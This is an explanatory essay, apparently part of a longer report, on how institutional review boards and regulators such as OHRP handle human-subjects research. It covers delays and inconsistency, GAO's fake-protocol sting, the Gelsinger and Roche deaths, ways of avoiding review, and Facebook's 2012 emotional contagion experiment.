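After publication, one complaint led to an investigation, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008). On November 6, 2007, OHRP found that the university had violated the Common Rule (OHRP, 2008). O'Reilly (2008) reported in American Medical News that OHRP ordered the hospitals to suspend data collection and that each hospital had to seek a review board's approval. According to Astral Codex Ten, some Detroit hospitals had no such board, and OHRP also wanted consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although most of the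 patients were unconscious.

Critics went further and said that OHRP had stopped the checklist itself. A commentary quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* claimed that Johns Hopkins had to halt the Michigan program and its plans for New Jersey and Rhode Island. OHRP denied this and said that any hospital could use the checklist if the only purpose was to improve care. Most likely, OHRP stopped the research in Michigan and delayed its extension to other states, while nurses remained free to use the checklist. Astral Codex Ten says the experiment resumed after a six-month shutdown and then showed that the checklist had saved about 1,500 lives. That order can't be right, because the main results had appeared in December 2006, almost a year before OHRP's finding.

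OHRP relented in February 2008, about 100 days after the finding. HHS, the health department that includes OHRP, announced that Michigan hospitals were now using the checklist solely for clinical purposes, so the research rules no longer applied and nobody needed a board's approval. It also urged hospitals nationwide to adopt the program. In a July letter to Pronovost about the planned extension to other states, HHS (2008) described hospitals that wanted the program because they believed it worked.

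This reasoning did not include an admission that the original finding was wrong. A hospital may tell its staff to follow a checklist without getting permission, but it may need a review board's permission to do the same thing in order to learn whether the checklist works. In this case the rule restricted measuring the checklist's effects but not using it, so the main loss was knowledge. Nobody can say how many infections resulted, because that depends on how many hospitals would otherwise have adopted the checklist sooner.

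### What happens when someone audits the reviewers

In Michigan, the board had let the work proceed, and a regulator checking afterward stopped it. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar case from 2002, in which OHRP halted a trial of fluid treatment for patients on ventilators after it had enrolled 400 of the 1,000 patients it needed. A panel of scientists unanimously praised the research and recommended restarting it, but the investigators had to wait about a year. A count of only the delays that boards cause would miss both cases.

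OHRP's interventions also change what boards do next. The office can punish a board for reviewing too little, as it did in the suspensions of 1998 to 2001, but a board that demands too much faces no comparable penalty. According to City Journal, researchers cannot appeal a board's decisions, and the institution's leaders are not allowed to overrule them. A cautious board will therefore demand more than it thinks necessary. Northwestern University's review office grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007, and Caroline Bledsoe, a professor there, said its overriding goal was to keep OHRP from finding it noncompliant.

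Researchers become cautious as well. Robert Wachter, who ran hospital medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Hospitalist that Johns Hopkins had the money to deal with the Michigan ruling, but that he would advise against a similar study if one of his trainees on a six-month rotation proposed it. An AI regulator that audited outside testers could make them just as cautious if it punished them for wrongly approving products but not for wrongly blocking them.

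### Money, time and inconsistency

Some estimates put the cost of complying with ethics rules as high as 15% of a study's budget, but the data are sparse and scattered. City Journal reports that one trial of oxygen levels for premature babies had to get consent before birth from mothers at risk of early delivery. This requirement added $200,000 to the trial's cost and two years to enrollment.

Approval times are better documented, although researchers measure them from different starting points. *COVID-19 pandemic response varies by clinical trial sponsor type* cites an average of 37 calendar days for full approval by American boards, a figure from the association that accredits research protection programs. Boards can also judge the same study differently. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* (Chaney, Rabuck and colleagues, 2008) summarizes a case in which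 31 boards reviewed the same study of genetics and disease. They rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to the full board.

| Review | Days to approval |
|---|---|
| Same genetics study, 7 expedited reviews | Mean 32, range 9 to 72 |
| Same genetics study, 24 full reviews | Mean 82, range 13 to 252 |
| Another multi-site study | Median 38, range 26 to 62 |

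Some variation is reasonable, since hospitals and their patients differ. But a protocol can't be both minimal and high risk for the same kind of patient, so some of these boards either wrongly approved the study or demanded something unnecessary. A study that needs every site must also wait for the slowest board, which in this example took 252 days, although another board completed a full review in 13.

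Part of the delay has ordinary administrative causes. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 approved trials at five University of California campuses and identified high workload as one factor. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* found that one committee took a median of 53 days to review large commercial trials, and traced the delay to duplicate scientific review. The FDA had already reviewed these protocols, and the committee could not alter them. After the institution trained the committee chairs and showed them their own figures, the slow committee became as fast as the others.

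A project called the "Real-Time IRB" achieved more, cutting its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, according to Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*. Most of the original 63 days must have been avoidable. Trials did not necessarily start 44 days sooner, though, because contracts and other preparations also take time.

The single-board rule for federally funded multi-site studies was meant to remove duplication between sites, but the results have been disappointing. Pearce cites research from 2023 that still found duplicate local reviews and slow starts, and other work concluding that the policy had often shifted the burden or added to it. Hospitals have to agree to rely on another institution's board, and those agreements can also cause delays. Chaney and colleagues report a similar problem in Britain, where researchers still needed local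 approval after the country introduced central committees. Critics called this two-tier system inefficient.

Central review has defenders. Bhatt, a researcher, told Medical Ethics Advisor that central boards handled multi-site trials much more efficiently and that he had seen no downside, although he thought local boards were useful for single-site studies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favors independent boards because they compete on speed and do not report to a university's leaders. However, these boards answer to paying customers, and they are now a large part of the system. Undark (2024) reports that in 2021 about half of the boards reviewing medical studies were for-profit.

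### Whitney, Pearce and their critics

Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, served on Stanford's review board for two years and believed it did good work. He changed his mind after moving to Baylor College of Medicine in 1999 and hearing scientists describe their dealings with boards. In one of his examples, a researcher wanted to touch volunteers with a swab that had touched another healthy person, and had to warn them about smallpox, which no longer exists in the wild. He blames the system more than the board members, who work under pressure from regulators, lawyers and Congress. He wants Congress to allow appeals, simplify consent and let low-risk studies go ahead without review.

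Drawing on the book, Astral Codex Ten's review estimates that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands by blocking or slowing useful studies. The boldest version of this claim, tens of thousands of deaths every year, is an extrapolation that its author holds with low confidence. That low confidence is warranted, because reaching 20,000 deaths a year would take three or four delays on the scale of ISIS-2, at about 6,000 deaths each. Few trials find such a large benefit for such a common disease, and critics chose ISIS-2 as an example because its result was so striking. However, even with a lower toll, boards could still cause more deaths than they prevent if they prevent as few as the review suggests.

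Joshua Pearce, an engineering researcher at Western University in Canada, attacks ethics review more broadly in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026). He argues that ethics delays kill far more people than they protect, and that terminally ill patients should decide for themselves whether to join a risky trial. Boards would ensure that these patients were well informed but could no longer refuse on their behalf. He would also replace much pre-approval testing with monitoring of treatments in use. He points to Japan, which allows some regenerative therapies onto the market conditionally while their makers collect more data.

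Much of his evidence is about drug regulators rather than ethics boards, which don't decide whether a drug may go on sale. The studies he cites on lives lost to delay mostly measure how long agencies such as the FDA took to approve drugs, or how much later a drug reached China, Japan or Europe than the United States. They support his general point that delay can kill, but they can't show how much of the delay is due to boards.

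Min-Fu Tsan made this objection in a published reply. According to Pearce, Tsan argued that the single-board rule had solved any problem with multi-site studies and that there was no evidence that board review delays clinical trials. He also argued that Pearce was treating experiments as therapy, and that dying patients could already seek unapproved drugs under the Right to Try Act of 2018. The claim about delay is too strong, given the 252-day review and the improvement under the Real-Time IRB, and the research on single boards contradicts the claim about multi-site studies. The point about therapy is stronger, since a patient who joins a randomized trial may get the placebo and an untested drug may do harm. Pearce answers that a chance of getting the drug is better than none.

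Pearce's own figures also need careful reading. He cites a median of 216 days to a central board's approval, but the count starts at a kickoff call and so includes the researchers' own preparation. His figure of 784 days for a stroke trial runs from the first submission to a regulatory authority until a site opened, a period that covers much besides ethics review. Since replying to Tsan, he has made a narrower claim that the evidence does support, that boards are one documented and "non-trivial" cause of delay within a larger system.

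Many researchers see the boards as little more than an irritation. Strahan, who once served on one, writes that most people in her position have complained about slow turnaround and fussy forms, but that it had never occurred to her before reading Whitney that the process could seriously harm society. Books about the system rarely include routine approvals like those in the 26-to-62-day study, so Whitney's cases are bound to look worse than average.

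Records of approval times have the opposite bias, because they leave out studies that researchers abandoned. The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten wanted to check how often a bipolar disorder questionnaire already used at his hospital agreed with expert diagnosis. The board insisted that patients sign in pen, but the ward allowed them only pencils. After months of such disputes, the board sent a list of 27 changes, and his team of four doctors gave up. All 807 of the California trials had won approval, so a project like his would not appear among them.

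## What ethics review missed: a fake device and two trial deaths

Boards also make the opposite mistake and approve studies they should have stopped. These false approvals are hard to count because usually nobody knows in advance which studies are bad. So in 2008 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, invented a bad study and sent it to three boards.

### The invented gel

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the test to Congress. His investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an office, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a gel to help women heal after surgery. According to the hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), the plan was for someone other than the surgeon to pour a liter of the gel, called Adhesiabloc, into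 the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room. The application described only 2.5% of the gel's contents.

The investigators chose three commercial boards that asked for relatively little paperwork. A manager at one board, Fox, thought the application was too poor to show to the board. It mentioned animal tests but included no results and no information about keeping the gel sterile. She worried that patients would get infections or sepsis. Another board, Argus, asked who made the gel, where the operations would take place and who would take the tissue samples. A member who said he had reviewed studies there for 15 years called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". GAO withdrew the application from both boards because its staff couldn't answer the questions.

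Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs that had sent the investigators a coupon for a free review, approved the study by seven votes to none. The board described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". Coast skipped a risk assessment because the investigators had claimed in their application that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. A search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The board's chair told congressional staff that she had not read the whole protocol. Coast mainly asked the applicant to rewrite the consent form for a fifth-grade reading level.

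Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told the committee that his company had been defrauded and that no regulation required it to check licenses or clearance numbers. He also presented a toxicology report that found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Coast had obtained the report only the day before the hearing, and no toxicologist could have assessed the 97.5% of the gel that the application left out.

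Dueber had a better argument about the forgery. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's license, although it was dated 1990 and Virginia doctors must renew theirs every two years. Fox and Argus rejected the study because the plan was bad, and they would presumably have done the same if the company had been real. Boards judge the information in an application and have no routine way to find out if it is false.

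Joanne Less of the FDA told the committee that a device this risky also needed her agency's permission, so the trial should never have started. But the company itself had to apply for that permission, and a company that had forged a clearance might not do so.

A sample of three boards, chosen for their light paperwork, can't show how often boards approve dangerous studies. Kutz said he did not know whether he had found isolated cases or signs of a much larger problem. Committee members also pointed to Coast's own records, which showed that it had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed over five years, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber disputed the figures and said Coast had approved more studies. A perfect approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than it seems, because a board can demand changes until a study is acceptable.

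### A board with a dog for president

GAO also invented an ethics review board. Its president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, and the names in GAO's online filings included April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona. HHS registered the board, then approved an assurance that listed it as the fake device company's reviewer. The company needed that assurance for federal funding.

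The investigators advertised the fake board with the slogan "Fast Approval!" Five real companies inquired, and a sixth sent a protocol and asked to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and did not involve a product that the FDA regulates, so the board could legally have approved the new site without registering. GAO turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

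The regulations required HHS to consider whether a board was adequate before approving an assurance. OHRP had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and its director, Jerry Menikoff, compared the register to a phone book. HHS officials said closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because the agencies that award grants examine applicants far more carefully. That is probably true of federally funded studies, but it doesn't help people in private ones. One of the boards that refused the gel said the assurance number had made the fake company more credible. OHRP later added a notice to its website that registration is not evidence of a board's competence.

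### What became of Coast

The FDA had already inspected Coast in 2007 after a complaint. In March 2008 it sent a warning letter about a fast-track review by someone with only a high school education, and barred the company from using that procedure. The agency also criticized incomplete minutes (FDA, 2008), and Coast replied that it had hired someone to take them. Seven months later, the minutes recorded the board's unanimous vote for the gel. The inspectors had focused on the complaint, and better records did not improve the board's judgment.

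After the hearing, Coast IRB (2009) announced twelve reforms. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) reports that Coast then agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into the roughly 300 it oversaw, which were run by some 3,000 investigators. The agency had no specific evidence that any of these studies was unsafe and called the step precautionary. Major customers left, and within two weeks Coast was closing (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

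### Jesse Gelsinger

No patient received Adhesiabloc, but Jesse Gelsinger was a real volunteer. He was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which diet and drugs controlled. On September 13, 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The trial tested safety, and he did not expect it to cure him. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

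The university's review board, the FDA and an advisory committee at NIH had all examined the trial in advance. They knew it was risky because monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses. The consent form that went to the NIH committee mentioned the monkeys, but the one Gelsinger signed did not.

The more serious failures came after approval. Some earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the researchers should have stopped the trial and consulted the FDA, but they continued. The FDA also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for him to qualify when he received the injection. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington paid a total of just over $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the Justice Department's civil allegations that reports to the FDA, NIH and the review boards had misrepresented what was happening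 to the volunteers. If the allegations were true, the board could not have discovered the problem by reading its files, and someone would have had to look at the laboratory results.

Money may have played a part. James Wilson, who directed the institute running the trial, had founded a gene therapy company and owned part of it, and the university held shares too. In 2009, a member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce recalled that the FDA had found several breaches of the rules, including poor consent procedures, by researchers, one of whom had a possible financial interest. Nobody has shown that this interest caused the breaches. The failure was in the university's approval, since it knew about the interest before the trial began and allowed it while standing to gain itself.

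### Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. On May 4, 2001, she inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals and that doctors once used to treat high blood pressure. She soon developed a cough. Her lungs then failed, and she died on June 2.

The researcher, Alkis Togias, had told the board about a few published studies in which some 20 people inhaled the drug without reported harm. He searched PubMed, a database of medical papers that then went back only to the 1960s, and missed reports from the 1950s linking hexamethonium to lung damage. In July 2001, OHRP faulted both Togias and the board for missing these reports. It said ordinary database and internet searches, and recent textbooks on lung disease, would have revealed the link. The consent form called hexamethonium a "medication"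 and did not say that inhaling it was experimental.

The first volunteer to inhale the drug developed a cough that lasted about a week, and Togias did not promptly report it to the board. Roche was the third volunteer. A better literature search before approval could have prevented her death, and so could pausing the study after the first volunteer's cough.

Prompt reports are useful only if the board acts on them. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, a whistleblower warned the oversight board about fraud in the data, and the board allegedly did nothing. Researchers also have little reason to report their own mistakes. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) suggests copying a US aviation program that does not punish pilots who report an error before someone else does. This is only an idea from a half-day workshop, but it addresses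 the failure to report that contributed to both deaths.

### What boards talk about

Many boards pay little attention to the issues that mattered most in these cases. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009, covering reviews of 104 protocols. For each protocol, they identified which applicable Common Rule criteria the application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board discussed them.

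| Criterion | Reviews that needed to discuss it | Reviews that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Reducing risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |

Boards questioned the consent process or asked for changes to it in 88% of reviews, so Coast's request for simpler wording was fairly typical, although its failure to ask about anything else may not have been. Correcting a sentence in a form doesn't require much knowledge of the drug, whereas comparing risks with benefits requires expertise and invites disagreement.

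Board members who didn't raise a point in a meeting may have considered it privately and been satisfied. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz calls the conversations thoughtful and serious, though he says they "sometimes don't cover everything". He suggests that boards could leave consent forms to their staff and spend the time on safety. That seems sensible, especially since the recorded boards were at leading institutions and ordinary boards may well do worse.

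### Do boards protect people at all?

Nobody knows how much harm boards prevent. In 2023 GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well boards protect research subjects, although official bodies had recommended this since 1998. The agencies check whether the country's roughly 2,300 boards follow the regulations, but rarely. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. OHRP averaged seven, less than 1% of the boards it oversees, and had three or four people working on compliance.

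Inspection results depend heavily on who inspects. The FDA gave its most serious rating in only 4% of cases, usually for poor minutes or missing written procedures. OHRP found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections, but it did only 29 of them. It examines 30 to 50 studies on each visit, while the FDA examines three at most. OHRP was stricter still around the time of the suspensions. According to Relias Media's *Common compliance problems*, only 13 of the 155 institutions that received OHRP compliance letters between October 1998 and June 2002 had no citation.

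GAO made four recommendations, and GAO has tracked them since. This was their status in December 2025:

| Recommendation | Status | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OHRP should collect accurate counts of the studies each board reviews | Open, partly addressed | A revised form was awaiting approval; OHRP said staff cuts had slowed the work |
| OHRP should assess each year whether it inspects enough boards | Open | OHRP was developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect |
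| The FDA should do the same | Open, partly addressed | The FDA planned to inspect independent boards at least every five years |
| HHS should bring experts together to find ways of measuring effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented | Experts met and discussed several methods; HHS adopted none |

The FDA's review of its own inspections found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 visits a year, about three times the current number. GAO closed the recommendation on measuring effectiveness because the meetings took place, but the agencies still have no measure.

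### What the record leaves out

Defenders of the boards can argue that most of the good the boards do is invisible. A researcher who expects objections may drop a dangerous idea before writing it down, or add a safety check the board would have demanded. The board then approves the application, and no record remains of the original plan. This is a more careful version of Charles McCarthy's claim that abuses were scarce because the policy worked. It is plausible, but the same fear of objections also discourages useful studies.

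GAO also notes that it is hard to tell how much of a trial's safety is due to the board, because sponsors, universities and researchers protect subjects too. HHS considered a national database of research injuries, which might have allowed comparisons between boards, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid.

Most research does not address the question. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls et al., 2015) found that 53% of the studies it examined looked at how committees were set up and run, and 28% at how long review took. Only 13% compared committees' performance with existing standards or laws.

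A larger and fairer version of GAO's test would be a good start. A hundred boards could agree to receive a few invented protocols at unannounced times, some seriously flawed and some sound, to measure both false approvals and false blocks. If two-thirds of the boards refused a flawed protocol, the true refusal rate would probably be within nine percentage points of that. GAO's result, two refusals out of three, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The larger test would also give a realistic value for s, the share of flaws that review catches, to replace the 50% assumed in the calculation for the airline's chatbot.

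Invented protocols can't measure deterrence, however. To measure it, a trial would have to randomly assign researchers either to face a board or only to register their plan and accept an audit later, and tell them which before they designed a study. Experts who didn't know the assignments could then compare the designs. If researchers abandoned or improved ideas because they expected review, the two groups' designs would differ.

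Comparing injuries would be much harder. If one participant in 1,000 suffered a serious avoidable injury without review, and review halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 participants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. About 38,000 people took part in the trials behind the 50 new therapies that the FDA's drug center approved in 2021. The trial would also have to be limited to low-risk studies, because exempting dangerous ones from review would be irresponsible. Injuries are rarer in low-risk studies, so it would need even more participants. The quality of study designs is therefore more practical to measure, although it is only a proxy for harm.

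Any such study also needs boards willing to take part. Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues (2020) tried to study the single boards that review multi-site trials, but the four largest commercial ones declined (*When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*). Congress could make participation a condition of registration, which currently requires little more than a list of names and an address.

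## How researchers and companies avoided review

A review board can protect people only in the studies it reviews. Researchers who expected a slow or pointless review had several ways to keep a study away from the board or send it to an easier one, and most of these were legal. Technology companies seldom needed them, because the federal rules apply mainly to government-funded research and products that the FDA regulates. Some of these companies later set up their own review boards, but there were soon reports that products had bypassed those boards too.

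### Changing the study or changing its name

A hospital that tries a new procedure can call the project quality improvement instead of research. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) notes that studies of infection checklists often get this label and so need neither a board's review nor participants' consent. The label depends on the project's purpose, and the Michigan checklist eventually avoided review on that basis.

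Researchers can also design a study to be exempt. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) describes an experiment in six countries that used Meta's advertising platform to test messages encouraging Covid-19 vaccination. The platform randomly showed people different versions of an ad, and the researchers compared how often people clicked through to vaccine sign-up sites. Because the researchers saw only totals and no individual data, the University of Texas at Austin's board ruled the study exempt and let them proceed without asking for consent. This design protected privacy well but would not have protected anyone from a misleading ad, although that risk was small here.

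Research on old records and stored samples can also be exempt if the researcher records nothing that identifies a person, but this route isn't always quick. The Institute for Progress describes a rare disease study that used only stored samples and still took two and a half years to approve. The university made the researchers work through its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft. An independent board that later saw an anonymized version said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the decision would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days.

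A researcher who switches to old records to avoid a review board may also publish a less reliable result, because the patients whose doctors chose a treatment may have been healthier to begin with than those who didn't receive it. Random assignment, as in ISIS-2, avoids this problem, but it is impossible with patients treated years ago. Other researchers give up on their studies, like the psychiatrist whose board required pens in a ward that allowed only pencils.

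None of these choices is improper in itself. A researcher who removes names from her data has adapted to the rules, and this makes her subjects safer. She is evading the rules if her description differs from what she does, or if she hides something that would have changed the reviewers' decision. The table gives invented examples.

| Route | Adaptation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Quality improvement | A hospital tests a checklist to improve its own wards | A team plans a general study and leaves that out of its description |
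| Exempt design | The researcher receives only totals | The researcher keeps a list linking answers to names |
| Old records | The samples already existed | Doctors order extra tests so that there will be records to study |
| Choosing a board | A company picks a board that knows the field | A company takes a rejected study to a second board and hides the rejection |

### Choosing the board

Companies that test drugs have the most freedom to choose their reviewers. They can hire an independent board, which GAO defines as one with no tie to an organization that conducts or sponsors research. Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. University researchers usually have to use their own institution's board. The institution may send later-stage trials to an independent board while keeping its researchers' own projects in-house, according to GAO's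 report, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023).

The growth of independent boards doesn't prove that companies are looking for lenient reviewers. Anyone running a trial at fifty sites has an obvious reason to want one review instead of fifty, and the single-board rule for federally funded studies may send more work to independent boards because they have more experience serving as the only board. The companies that replied when GAO advertised its fake board with the slogan "Fast Approval!" showed that they wanted a fast review, but not necessarily a lenient one.

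In a 2020 letter asking GAO to investigate, three senators argued that a board paid by the companies it reviews has an incentive to approve as many studies as it can, as fast as it can (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). They also pointed out that more than a dozen independent boards had merged into two large firms, WCG and Advarra. The senators treated GAO's later findings as confirmation of their concerns. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023) emphasizes that at least four of the six independent boards GAO looked at did not adequately monitor studies after approving them and made no routine site visits.

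The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that GAO's report did not fully confirm the senators' suspicion of private investment. That reading fits the evidence better. Three of the 11 experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to please a client. Their opinion is informed, but GAO did not compare the boards' decisions. Weak monitoring after approval is also an old complaint about university boards.

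The Institute for Progress favors independent boards, partly because they don't report to a university's leaders. It also argues that competition makes these boards faster but no less strict. They follow the same federal rules as other boards, and a failed inspection could put them out of business. They see many similar studies, so they learn where the problems usually are.

There is reasonable evidence that central review is faster. In a trial of influenza vaccines for heart patients, sites that handed their review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others, although some of them still repeated parts of the review locally. The Institute is right that there is no evidence that institutional boards are ethically superior, but nobody has shown that independent boards are as careful. Its point about inspections depends on the FDA keeping to its plan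 to inspect independent boards more regularly. Mergers weaken its point about competition, because a company choosing between two large firms has limited choice.

Jonathan Green, who directs the NIH office that protects research subjects, says in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* that every board has a conflict of interest, whether it belongs to a medical center or to investors. Penn Medicine describes a proposal by Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld for nonprofit boards that would be independent of research institutions but use the efficient methods of commercial boards. This would reduce the conflict but not eliminate it, because a nonprofit board would still need customers.

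### Facebook's experiment on emotions

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its selection of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook then showed one group of users fewer positive posts and another group fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages.

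The researchers measured the words that people used in their own posts that week.

| What Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Some negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

These effects are tiny. Users who posted wrote about 200 words each during the week, so hiding positive posts led them to write roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. It reduced the total amount they wrote by more, about 3%, or six or seven words each. Word counts are only a rough guide to mood, and a few users who were already depressed could have felt much worse without visibly changing the average.

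Adam Kramer worked for Facebook, but Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University and Jamie Guillory was his doctoral student, so Cornell's rules on human subjects could have applied. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects each party's statements. Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, so its board concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that no review was required. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, agreed that federal policy did not require one, according to VentureBeat. The published paper credits all three authors with designing the experiment, but by Cornell's reasoning this did not matter as long as Facebook alone dealt with the users and their data.

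The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* requires a review board's approval for research on people. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told reporters that she had been concerned about the ethics but that the authors had said their university's board had approved the study as work on an existing dataset. She had chaired a review board herself and thought the journal should not second-guess one. But Cornell's board had decided only that it did not need to review the study. Facebook had done its own review, but Fiske could not say what kind. The journal relied on Cornell, which left the matter to Facebook, so no outsider with the power to block the experiment examined it before it ran.

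The paper appeared in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The authors had argued in the paper that accepting those terms amounted to informed consent. In July the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published a formal statement, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule and stood by the decision to publish, but he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. He quoted the authors as telling the journal that the project fell outside Cornell's program, which is not the same as approval.

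### The review process that Facebook built

Facebook outlined a new review process in October 2014, and *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described it in more detail two years later. An employee who wants to run a study must first propose it to a research lead, a specialist trained in ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine tests, such as changing the color of a button. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal subjects go to a panel of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. These studies can start only when all five agree that the benefits are clear and the possible harms have been dealt with.

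This resembles a university board's expedited and full review, with a stricter voting rule. The main difference is that Facebook's panel was less independent. Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You* (2016) reports that the five panel members were employees. They could consult outsiders, but no outsider sat on the panel, as one does on a university board. The panel also weighed benefits to Facebook, and Jackman's description does not mention asking users for consent. Facebook would probably have sent the 2012 experiment to the panel because it concerned emotions, but it is hard to say whether the panel would have refused it.

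*Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes a system like Facebook's at Microsoft Research, which Microsoft designed for people who study behavior on the web.

### Why a test can draw more criticism than an untested change

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Michelle Meyer (2015) defends company experiments more broadly. Companies constantly change their products, and most changes require no proof of safety beforehand. She argues that a responsible company should therefore test its changes on users. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some people version A and others version B, then compares the results. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding such a test more suspicious than giving everyone version A untested.

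She and her colleagues later looked for this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one of them, people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce catheter infections. Some read that he had printed safety precautions on doctors' badges, some that he had put them on posters, and some that he had randomly assigned patients to one or the other to learn which worked better. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant very appropriate, the badges scored 3.9, the posters 4.4, and the experiment 2.7.

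The team repeated the exercise in seven areas outside ordinary medical care. This table gives the share of participants who called each decision inappropriate.

| Subject | Policy A for all | Policy B for all | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
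| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Experiments drew more objections in every row, although the difference for basic income was too small to be meaningful. Most participants did not object to any of the decisions, so the finding concerns a sizable minority. Consent explains part of the difference. In the four studies where the researchers analyzed written comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1% of people who read about a policy imposed on everyone raised this complaint, although nobody had asked those affected by the policy either.

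Mazar and colleagues ran seven replications and concluded that experiment aversion was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the one direct replication had reproduced the effect and the other six had changed the original scenarios in several ways. Both groups could be partly right if the aversion is real but depends on how the experiment is described.

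Meyer's argument works best when the company could reasonably have given either version to everyone. Facebook's experiment meets that condition only partly. Facebook already filtered posts and had good reason to learn how its filter affected people. But it hid friends' good news to see whether readers became gloomier, and it would not have offered that change to all its users as an improvement. Some critics may therefore have objected to the treatment itself, which is different from the illusion Meyer describes.

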